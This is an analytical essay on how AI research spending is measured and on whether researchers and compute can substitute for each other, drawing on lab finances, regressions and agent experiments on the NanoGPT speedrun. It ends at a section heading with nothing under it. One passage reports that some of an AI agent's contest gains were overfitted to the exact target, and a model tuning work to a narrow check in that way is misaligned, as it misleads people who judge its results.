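Government totals depend on what counts as AI research. US federal totals usually combine civilian grants with unclassified defense research. A grant for machine learning theory clearly belongs in them, but it is less clear how much of the cost of a new drone or a national supercomputer should be included. Public totals leave out classified military and intelligence programs, so they can be far below what the government actually spends, even if every agency reports accurately.

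In its 2017 survey of the field, AI Impacts listed about $200 million a year for the National Science Foundation (NSF) division closest to AI, and a planned Pentagon request of $12 billion to $15 billion for AI weapons technology. The Pentagon figure is at least 60 times as large, but an unknown part of it was for things other than research. Depending on how much of that request an analyst counts, either the military or the NSF could appear to be the main public funder of AI research.

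Estimates for China vary for similar reasons, and also because much of the money passes through local governments and state-backed investment funds. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a fund announces a target of 100 billion yuan, raises 40 billion, and invests 20 billion in AI companies, which spend 5 billion of it on research. At seven yuan to the dollar, the fund's contribution is $14 billion if an analyst counts the announced target and $0.7 billion if she counts only the research spending. Converting at 3.5 yuan to the dollar, to allow for lower Chinese prices, would double both figures. Two analysts could therefore differ 40-fold about this one fund, and their guesses about military research could add to the disagreement over China's total.

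Some official figures are not AI budgets. In 2016, the Chinese government said it planned to create an AI market worth 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, by 2018, which was a goal for the size of the industry. A survey that includes this figure also lists 26 trillion yen over five years for Japan, but that amount was for the country's whole science and technology plan.

### Early attempts to size the field

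Muehlhauser and Sinick (2014) tried to measure the field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. They argued that forecasters should relate progress to money, quality-adjusted researcher-years, and computing power instead of calendar years.

They found little data on any of these, so they compared AI with the rest of computer science. AI accounted for about 10% of the publications, 8% of the journals and 13% of the Turing Awards. But the database they used listed almost twice as many organizations working on AI and related fields as on all of computer science, which is impossible if AI is part of it.

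Muehlhauser and Sinick made only a rough estimate of the NSF's AI funding. The NSF division closest to AI received $169 million in 2011 and had three programs, only one of them mainly about AI. They assumed that each program got a third of the money, which gave AI $56 million, or 9% of the NSF's computer science budget. The same method gives 6% for 2012, although the division's funding rose by 4%, because the computer science budget grew by almost half. That growth seems to reflect a change in what the NSF counted as computer science. Muehlhauser and Sinick had not yet looked into AI funding from companies, the military or other countries.

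AI Impacts filled some of these gaps in its 2017 survey by including startup investment and announcements by foreign governments. It acknowledged that the survey lacked private funding other than share purchases, and this omission left out Google's spending on its own laboratories. The survey's figure of $5 billion for investment in all AI startups in 2016 is about a quarter of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2025.

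### Dollars from different years and countries

That last comparison uses 2016 dollars and 2025 dollars, which did not buy the same things. Suppose that over some period the price of a given amount of computing falls by 90% and researchers' pay triples. Research that once cost $5 billion would then cost $1 billion at a laboratory that spends 80% of its money on compute, $2.7 billion at one that splits its money evenly between compute and researchers, and $15 billion for a group of theorists who use no computing, so no single price index can be right for all three.

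That is why no ready-made index fits AI research. The weights also change over time, as they did at MiniMax, where an index that kept the early weights would have underweighted the price of computing.

Exchange rates raise the same problem between countries. Suppose Chinese researchers cost half as much as American ones, while computing costs 20% more in China because of export controls. For a laboratory that spends 80% of its budget on compute, the two differences roughly cancel, and a dollar buys about the same amount of research in either country. Economists often adjust for China's lower prices with an index based on the whole economy. If that index doubled the value of each dollar, this laboratory would look about twice as well funded as it was.

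### What laboratories could disclose

Cunningham and colleagues would like each laboratory to publish its total yearly research spending and a price index that it builds itself. They also want to know how the total divides between people, data, experimental compute and research inference, and how many staff at each level of seniority are researchers rather than engineers. There are almost no estimates of spending on data, though outsiders might be able to estimate part of it by looking at companies that supply training data to laboratories, such as Surge AI and Scale AI.

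*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposed in March 2026 that companies publish the share of their research spending that goes to compute. The paper rates this figure as only moderately sensitive, because it would show how a company divides its money but not what its models can do or which techniques it uses.

Companies have stronger reasons to keep other figures secret. A breakdown of compute by activity would reveal to competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many laboratories stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining. Publishing salaries could attract public criticism and cause friction among employees, and publishing staff performance targets could reveal the company's research strategy.

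The compute share may be more sensitive than the paper's rating suggests once a company's total spending is known. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, so if it disclosed a compute share of 70%, competitors could calculate that it had spent $13.4 billion on R&D compute. Companies would also need common rules for valuing stock awards and classifying research inference, or two companies with the same chips and staff could report different percentages. A rising compute share could be hard to interpret because it might come from automation, larger training runs, more expensive chips or waste.

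To get around secrecy, the paper suggests that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. This would work better with many companies than with a few, because if only two reported, each could subtract its own figures from the total to learn the other's. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the reports, and a company that feared regulation might understate how much of its research it had automated. The paper proposes that independent organizations corroborate the figures or collect the data themselves.

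The compute share should be easier to verify than most of the proposed measures, because auditors already examine the spending behind it. MiniMax's listing document contains nearly everything needed to calculate it.

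## Statistical estimates: whether researchers and computing can replace each other

A laboratory that can't get more chips could hire more researchers, but they might not have the chips to run their experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate it for leading AI laboratories, using the figures they could find for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to only 25.

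### Inferring substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories reacted as computing became cheaper relative to pay. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will shift toward the cheaper input, and it will shift further if that input is a good replacement for the other. With the constant-elasticity function from the theory, this gives an equation that a regression can estimate:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + constant

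K is research compute, H is headcount, w is pay per employee and r is the price of a unit of compute. When pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, the laboratory raises its compute per employee by σ%.

Suppose the price of compute halves and pay stays the same. If σ is 2.58, a laboratory will use six times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill will triple relative to its payroll. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much compute per employee, and the ratio of its compute bill to its payroll will not change. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount of compute per employee, and its compute bill will halve relative to its payroll.

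The regression gives each company its own constant, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time, not from permanent differences between companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

### Two answers from the same data

The regression on raw compute gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. But raw compute may be the wrong input to measure, because researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow. An experiment that was informative when models were small may reveal little about a model a thousand times larger.

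Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute that the laboratory uses to train its models. The equation gains a term:

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

T is training compute. The constant now also accounts for experiments being smaller than the final model. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many, but the estimate of σ doesn't change as long as that fraction stays the same.

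This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the standard error is 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data, so the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments, and vice versa.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how the same history can produce such different answers. Its payroll grows from $10 million to $100 million, with pay per person unchanged, while its spending on research compute grows from $10 million to $1 billion. Over the same years, the price of compute falls by 90% and the laboratory's models come to need 1,000 times as much training compute.

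The laboratory now has 100 times as much raw compute per employee, after a tenfold fall in the price of compute, which implies a σ of 2. But each near-frontier experiment now takes 1,000 times as much compute, so the laboratory can run only as many as it did before. Experiments per employee have fallen tenfold and the price of an experiment has risen 100-fold, which implies a σ of 0.5.

Compute's share of this laboratory's spending rises from 50% to 91% however an economist measures it. The laboratory may have bought a lot of compute as it became cheap, or it may have kept paying for compute it couldn't do without as it became expensive. Either could also explain the rise in MiniMax's compute share.

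### Testing the data

The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year.

This assumption, that K is one third of T, nearly invalidates the version with near-frontier experiments. It fixes the number of experiments a laboratory can run, when the regression is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. It also puts the same data on both sides of the equation. Once the duplicate terms cancel, the regression only relates headcount to prices and training compute.

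If no laboratory had ever changed its headcount, the left side of the equation would equal ln T plus a constant for each company. The regression would fit perfectly, with a coefficient of one on ln T and zero on relative prices, so the estimate of σ would be zero whatever the true relationship between researchers and experiments. Real headcounts did change, but having ln T on both sides probably helps explain why this regression accounts for 98% of the variation in the data.

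The estimate of σ changed a great deal when Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the raw-compute version. They point out that it shouldn't have changed if that version were correct, so the result seems to favor the version with near-frontier experiments. But any error in the training figures enters both sides of the equation, and this could have changed the estimate even if the raw-compute version were correct. The figures must contain some errors, because Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's figure for years in which a company released no major model.

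The assumed ratio of one third also looks much too low. According to the cost reconstructions, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs in 2024, which is 27 times the assumed ratio. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the $3 billion that press reports attributed to training probably covered much more than final runs.

A ratio that is too low in every year wouldn't affect σ, but one that changed over time would. If the ratio really rose 27-fold while pay rose 1,000-fold (an invented figure) relative to the price of compute, the raw-compute estimate would be too low by about 0.5. If the ratio fell, the estimate would be too high.

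The pay data are also incomplete. DeepMind's accounts cover 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. They assumed that salary was always 40% of total pay, which is hard to believe because the companies' share awards have grown so much. If total pay rose faster than they assumed, the true σ is lower than their estimate. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and the true σ is higher if those staff grew fastest.

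Prices and choices can also influence each other. A new research method might make researchers more valuable and let each of them use more compute, so pay and compute per employee would rise together without companies replacing researchers with compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price changes predicted by local wages for skilled workers. This made little difference to their estimates, but wages in San Francisco and London rose over the same years in which models grew, so the method can't fully separate the response to prices from other changes over that period.

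They ran several other checks:

| Version | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Price changes predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar. That description is generous for raw compute, because the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which implies complements, and the 95% interval around 1.49 runs from about 0.2 to 2.8. The estimates for near-frontier experiments are more stable, but they all rely on the duplicated data. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings "inconclusive".

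### Estimates from research papers

Research papers offer more data than laboratories because there are far more of them. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, studied 136 models from papers on image recognition and object detection published between 2012 and 2021. They measured how far each model improved on the usual baseline at the time, and related that improvement to the compute used in training and the quality of the team.

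To measure quality, they trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning publications. For each paper, the network compressed its authors' track records into one number, then used that number to predict the paper's citations and the standing of its journal or conference. They used the number as their measure of the team's human capital.

With both tasks combined, 1% more compute was associated with 0.145% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.278%. Doubling compute would therefore speed up progress by about 11%, and doubling human capital by 21%. A laboratory that set its budget by these figures would spend 34% of it on compute. The different versions of the model give shares of 29 to 44%, well above the 3 to 20% that American science and engineering fields spend on equipment. The paper's estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1.

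Besiroglu and colleagues counted only the compute for final training runs. They note that if the ratio of trial runs to final runs varied between papers, the noise would make compute look less important than it was. The human capital score may also capture some of the effect of compute, because people at rich laboratories can earn citations with large training runs. Their method for estimating σ is an approximation that works best when σ is near 1, so it is better for checking whether 1 is reasonable than for detecting a value far from 1.

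MiniMax's 80% share for compute in 2025 is hard to reconcile with these results. Cheaper chips could explain a rise from 34% to 80% if σ were 2 and researchers' pay had risen about eightfold relative to the price of compute. More likely, a few academics improving an image classifier and a company building large language models need different mixtures of people and chips.

### Fifty years of progress

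*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares about five decades of AI papers, patents and test results with the growth of computing power and the number of computer scientists in the United States. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents of 0.2 for compute and 0.8 for labor. The exponents come from the American research services industry, where employees receive about 80% of the value it adds.

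The model accounts for 88% of the variation in papers and 93% in patents, even though Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose its exponents to fit the history of AI. This is a weak test, however, because any two series that rise steadily for decades will be closely correlated.

They conclude that the contribution of researchers is underappreciated, but their growth rates don't show this. Computing power doubled about every two years, and with an exponent of 0.2 that alone would double output every ten years. Papers and patents did double about every ten years, which leaves no growth to attribute to an increase in the number of researchers. The 80% weight on labor comes from payrolls in a broad industry, and the history of AI adds little evidence for it.

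The model fits recent progress less well. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index of progress from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. With a constant number of researchers and an exponent of 0.2 on compute, compute would have had to double every six or seven months to produce that growth. The compute used to train milestone models grew about that fast between 2010 and 2022, but Douglas and Verstyuk's measure covers all American computing and assumes that AI's share of it stayed constant. They acknowledge that the share probably grew. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022.

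### Whether compute is a bottleneck

AI systems that can do research work have made σ more important. A laboratory could soon have far more research labor than it could hire, but not many more chips for experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of compute would then limit progress. As an illustration, they cited an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing.

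Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, works out what such figures imply. If compute is fixed and has the same weight as labor, a σ of about 0.7 means that even unlimited labor could speed up algorithmic progress only sixfold. This cap rises to 32-fold at a σ of 0.83 and disappears at 1.

Davidson thinks substitution should be easier in AI research than in a factory. Researchers with more time to think can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the hopeless ones early, while a washing machine factory has few similar options. Researchers can also choose among several ways to improve a model, some of which take little compute.

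He also distrusts the manufacturing figures. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, but AI systems could increase research labor many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganize around a plentiful input. The figures also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones.

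More efficient algorithms can also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips. If algorithms had improved as fast as the price of compute fell relative to researchers' pay, both the quantity of effective compute and the change in its price would have been larger than Whitfill and Wu assumed, and their raw-compute estimate of 2.58 would fall to about 1.8.

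Forethought's note concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because Davidson finds a cap below tenfold implausible and one below 30-fold doubtful. This is the weakest part of the case, because the cap follows directly from σ once the weights are fixed, so his intuition about the cap is equivalent to an intuition about σ. He did, however, form that intuition by talking to AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labor.

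A skeptic could object that cheaper small experiments don't help if researchers have to test ideas at close to full scale. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small runs. He adds that the world has enough compute to run fewer near-frontier experiments than it did a decade ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of compute. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over that period, but it did not.

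Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, responds that experiments described as "small" now use much more computing than they once did. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small compared with training GPT-4 but enormous by the standards of a few years earlier. Laboratories may therefore have kept progressing without full-scale tests because their medium-sized tests kept growing.

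Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago also sorted inventions in language modeling by whether they help at small scale. They tested several on a model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at that size together cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.5. They put the gain from the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, at 10- to 50-fold, but only at large scale. They estimate that inventions that depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

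That 99% comes almost entirely from the transformer and a few of its derivatives. The team tested only one size of model, so their evidence about large scale comes from the literature, and they left out post-training, where experiments often use smaller models. Researchers may also be able to invent a technique at small scale even if it helps only at large scale. One of Josephson's examples, a memory-saving technique called multi-query attention, came out in 2019 after tests mainly on small models, where it made little difference, and it took large models to show that it was useful.

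Broader estimates also suggest that algorithmic progress depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to almost 100-fold at frontier scale and less than eightfold at small scale, so a laboratory that tested only small models would have seen a small part of the progress.

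Davidson and Josephson both think researchers can learn from experiments well below the size of the largest model, but they disagree about how much smaller the experiments can be. A laboratory that spends nine times as much on experiments as on final runs could do 900 experiments at 1% of the final run's size. It could do only 33 at the ratio Whitfill and Wu assumed. If 1% is large enough, OpenAI had ample computing for more researchers in 2024. If experiments must be at least a tenth of the final run's size, it could have run at most 90.

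In a later note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (2026) judge that the evidence for bottlenecks in experiments, data or other compute is not overwhelming.

### Choosing between chips and hiring

For a laboratory that already divides its money well, σ matters mostly when it expands one input much more than the other. Suppose a laboratory spends $80 million on compute and $20 million on researchers, in line with MiniMax's proportions, and then gets another $100 million. If prices don't change and it keeps the same proportions, research effort doubles whatever σ is. If it spends all the new money on one input, effort grows by these factors:

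| σ | All on chips | All on researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.97 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 1.91 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.20 |
| 0 | no gain | no gain |

Unless σ is close to zero, such a laboratory loses little by spending all the new money on chips, so MiniMax's choice to spend 96% of its increase on compute seems reasonable, at least for a while. Spending the new money on hiring would be riskier, because it would multiply the staff by six while the chips stayed the same.

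But if experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, the result depends on how the laboratory uses the chips. If it trains each final model with 2.25 times as much compute, it can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

The table assumes that the laboratory started with a good division between compute and researchers, but the older estimates imply that it didn't. With the exponents that Douglas and Verstyuk use, another $1 million would raise research effort by 4% if spent on researchers and by only 0.25% if spent on compute. With the shares from Besiroglu and colleagues, the figures are 3.3% and 0.4%. These estimates very probably don't describe a modern laboratory, because neither comes from a laboratory's own spending. If they were right for MiniMax, it could have gained enormously by selling compute time and hiring researchers. A manager would do better to start from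 the laboratory's current division and adjust it when chips sit idle or researchers wait in line for them.

Better data could narrow the range of σ considerably. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, which would be expensive, or that they vary AI labor instead of human labor, which would be cheaper. But AI agents may be worse than people at working out which experiments to skip, in which case the cheaper test would make substitution look harder than it is.

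The cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If σ, the elasticity of substitution, is 1, multiplying the gain from researchers alone by the gain from compute alone gives the gain from both. If the product is smaller than the gain from both, researchers and compute are complements, and if it is larger, they are substitutes. Assuming equal spending on each input, and that doubling both doubles research effort, the product would be 1.8 at a σ of 0.5, 2 at a σ of 1, and 2.1 at a σ of 2. Few managers can guess that precisely. Asking about tenfold increases would work better, because the corresponding products would be about 3, 10 and 19.

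Several years of data on one company's experimental compute, research headcount and pay would also help, because measured figures could then replace the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute.

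## Experiments: what extra dollars buy on a fixed problem

Company data rarely show what an extra dollar of research buys, because prices, staff and projects change along with the budget. An experiment can keep the problem the same and vary only the spending. In July 2026 METR did this with AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It compared the agents' progress per dollar with what people had achieved in the contest.

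### The contest

Contestants race to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on eight H100 chips until it predicts unseen web text to a set accuracy. They can change almost everything else about the training program, and each record-breaking program becomes the starting point for the next contestant. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half. One run at that speed costs about 40 cents at $2 per chip-hour.

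Much of the early progress came from ideas developed outside the contest. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast. Ideas copied from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3, and inventions made in the contest a factor of 1.6. METR estimates that the early records cost about $200 of labor for each 1% improvement. They were cheap because others had already paid for the research, and METR bases its main estimate on the later, more original records.

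### What people charge for 1%

METR interviewed two prolific contestants to find out how much work the records took. They estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours in total and improved the time by a combined 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. Most of those hours were spent on ideas that failed.

METR also had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind each record from its code and discussion. The estimates came to 13 hours per record and 10 hours per 1%. For the six records from the interviews, the estimated total was 37% too low. One of these estimates was about 7 hours because the final change was small, but the contestant had spent 40 hours reading and experimenting. METR therefore multiplied the AI's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

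This figure is very rough. With only six records to calibrate the AI judge, the 95% interval for the correction runs from 1.07 to 2.62, or from $1,600 to $3,900 per 1%. It also leaves out people who tried and never set a record. One contestant mentioned about 500 hours of thinking and chatting about ideas over the year, which would add 28 hours to each of his 18 records, more than the average he and the other contestant reported for a record. (METR's summary of the interviews puts this background work at only several days.)

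The cost of each 1% improvement stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the idea-production model, this corresponds to a β near zero, meaning that further gains were not getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

### The expenditure horizon

METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same improvement. At smaller budgets, the agent achieves more than people do for the same money, and at larger budgets it achieves less.

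On METR's graph, human progress is a straight line that rises by 1% for every $2,500. The agent's curve steps up whenever the agent finds a faster program, and the horizon is where the line overtakes the curve. To draw the curve, METR ran each of six models once, starting from record 78. Each run lasted up to five days and cost up to about $10,000, including chip time and model fees. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times.

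The horizons ranged from $0 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains were all noise, to $3,300 for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 achieved a speedup of about 1.5%. People would have charged about $3,750 for the same speedup, so most of the model's budget was poorly spent. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of the speedup, because some changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target.

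The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The highest assumption may fit a leading laboratory better than it fits the contest. A researcher who costs $1.25 million a year and works 2,000 hours costs $625 an hour, or $10,000 for 16 hours. If such researchers worked no faster than the contestants, the same agents would be worth about four times as much to the laboratory.

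### Why the agents' returns flatten

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard. It picks the low apples quickly and cheaply, but it can't reach the rest. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of possible improvements still left is:

h × e^(−ax − by) + (1 − h) × e^(−by)

Here h is the share within the agent's reach, x is spending on agents and y is spending on people. The constants a and b set how fast agents and people, respectively, find improvements.

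Suppose an agent can reach 30% of the possible improvements, and with each $1,000 it finds half of the reachable ones that are left. It finds 15% of all improvements with the first $1,000 and 7.5% with the next, but it never gets past 30%. If people find 5% of all remaining improvements with each $1,000, they overtake the agent when each has spent about $6,900. A second run of the same agent from where the first stopped would find very little.

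Spending the full $6,900 on the agent would be a mistake, however, because after about $2,400 the next dollar does more if it goes to people. By then the agent has found what would have cost about $5,400 in human labor, a saving of $3,000. Under the model, the best plan is therefore to spend on agents first, then on people, and to go back to agents when a better one comes out.

METR's results fit the orchard model only loosely. The curves did flatten, but newer AI models kept finding small gains well into the thousands of dollars, with each doubling of the budget adding roughly the same amount. That looks more like steadily diminishing returns than a hard ceiling. The orchard model also assumes that progress depends only on thinking, not on the chips needed to test ideas.

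### Where the money went

In most of METR's runs, experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost, and the rest went to running the agent. The human contestants' costs were mostly labor. The two whom METR interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent $3,000 to $4,000 in total on computing for those records. If the records took 24 hours each on average, as the six discussed in the interviews did, the labor was worth $90,000 and computing was 6 to 8% of the total. One of the two told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute", and they often worked on a single chip.

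Some of the difference comes from METR's setup. Each agent had 32 H100s available at all times, which METR thinks led the agents to run many wasteful experiments. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of the program, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. But if experiments cost $8,000 of a $10,000 run and a better setup needed only a quarter as many, they would still cost $2,000 of the new $4,000 total. An agent's thinking is cheap compared with a person's, so trying something is often cheaper than working out whether it is worth trying.

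A less wasteful setup would hardly change the horizon. Opus 4.8's 1.5% gain was worth $3,750 in human labor, so its horizon could not have exceeded $3,750 even if the agent had cost nothing. The setup would matter much more to users, who would pay less for the same gain.

Computing's share of research costs therefore depends on who does the research as well as on the problem. Replacing some researchers with agents could sharply raise computing's share of a laboratory's budget, even if each experiment cost the same as before.

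### Ideas that need a large budget

A contest with a small model favors ideas that work on small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such a contest leaves out, measuring each advance by its gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The experiments started with a small transformer and changed one part at a time, such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training). Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, the changes made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separately measured gains would have given 21.7, so this method can greatly overstate the combined gain.

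Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. The transformer's advantage grew with the budget, from 7.9-fold at the easy accuracy target used for the earlier figure to 29-fold at a harder one. But a transformer without four later refinements stayed about the same distance behind a modern one at every size.

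If these trends extend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, the transformer gives a 352-fold gain. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies that by 3.7, and changes that help equally at every size multiply it by another 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance, whose benefits depend on size, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

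The same idea can therefore be far more useful to a laboratory with more chips. A group with a tiny budget would have gained perhaps eightfold from the transformer and its later refinements, while a leading laboratory in 2023 gained several hundredfold. Buying more hardware makes existing ideas more useful, including those published for free.

Small budgets also make such ideas harder to recognize. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* tested advances of this kind on a small model and found that they had no effect or made it slightly worse.

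The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which makes it harder to separate the contribution of researchers from that of hardware. Suppose a laboratory trains the same kind of transformer every year and only increases the budget. Its algorithms would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the growth in algorithmic efficiency that forecasters credit to research effort may therefore come from larger training runs.

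The 352-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation from models that are tiny by current standards. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% in each direction, and the two size-dependent advances still accounted for most of the gain. But they found little earlier work on how to train LSTMs at different sizes, so better training settings might narrow the gap. Some earlier studies found that a model's design has little effect on how fast it improves with size. The experiments also leave out better data and everything since 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models.

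Small experiments can still produce ideas that matter at large scale. A contestant in the speedrun invented Muon, an optimizer that cut training time by 21%, and the developers of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, later adopted it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from a better optimizer was about the same at every size they tested. The speedrun may be a good way to find better optimizers but a poor way to find new architectures as important as the transformer.

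### How far the contest generalizes

The speedrun is unusually easy to experiment on because it has a single goal, progress comes in small regular steps, and anyone can check a result for a few dollars. At a leading laboratory, testing a new training method may take millions of dollars of computing. Agents that need hundreds of attempts would be much less useful there, though some of the work after pretraining is also cheap to test.

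Prior information about the contest may also have affected the agents' results. In separate runs starting from a 2024 record, Claude Opus 4.7 applied later improvements that it identified as known tricks from the contest. METR excluded those runs from its results, and no model had information about any record after number 78. But OpenAI and Anthropic have not said whether they train their models on the speedrun. Such training could make an agent look better early in a run, or leave it fewer improvements to find. Agents had also contributed to some of the records before number 78, so some of the easy improvements had already been made.

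Newer models have already made METR's numbers look dated. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* called the early results underwhelming but said the latest models could change that. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reported 153 runs with 18 models on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The agents started from a basic program that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

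These results aren't directly comparable with METR's, because the agents started far behind the human record and had more easy improvements left to find. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of the runs. Most models had similar ideas, but the best ones were better at experimenting. The best models repeated borderline tests before giving up on an idea, and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. So the value of an extra chip-hour depends on the skill of whoever plans the experiments.

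METR tested only agents working alone, but laboratories mostly use them alongside people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at people and agents working together. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even so, the modest gains of agents working alone on the speedrun are a poor guide to how much agents add to a well-staffed laboratory.

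### Randomly assigned budgets

A laboratory deciding whether to spend on chips or hiring would learn most from an experiment on its own teams. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) suggests giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labor too.

In a simple version, a laboratory would randomly assign comparable teams to four groups. One would get the usual resources, another twice the staff, another twice the compute, and the last twice as much of both. All would work on the same problem for the same time. Laboratories tend to give extra chips to their strongest teams, so random assignment would separate the effect of the chips from the strength of the teams. Comparing the four groups would show whether extra staff help more when they also have extra compute.

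No laboratory has published such an experiment, which would be hard to run. Few laboratories have dozens of comparable teams, and managers would have to underfund some promising projects. Teams also share what they learn, which would blur the differences between groups. A team that suddenly had twice the chips might need months to use them well. Ho and Whitfill point out that each test of what works at the largest scale could require a full frontier training run.

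An experiment with AI agents would be cheaper. In Prime Intellect's study, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, when the best run of Fable 5 had gained 280 steps. Given that variation, an experimenter would need at least a dozen runs per group to have a good chance of detecting a 20% difference. If a normal run used eight chips for a day, chip time for four groups of a dozen would cost less than $30,000 at $2 per chip-hour, plus the fees for the model. Testing whether labor and compute reinforce each other would take about twice as many runs. The result might hold only for the model tested, since better models get more out of each experiment.

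METR would also like people to work on the same problem with and without AI help, but considers this difficult to organize. Ho and Whitfill also propose taking ideas that worked in small training runs and testing them in larger ones. If most still helped, a laboratory could do much of its research on cheap experiments and would have less reason to fear a chip shortage.

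## Surveys and interviews: what researchers say holds them back

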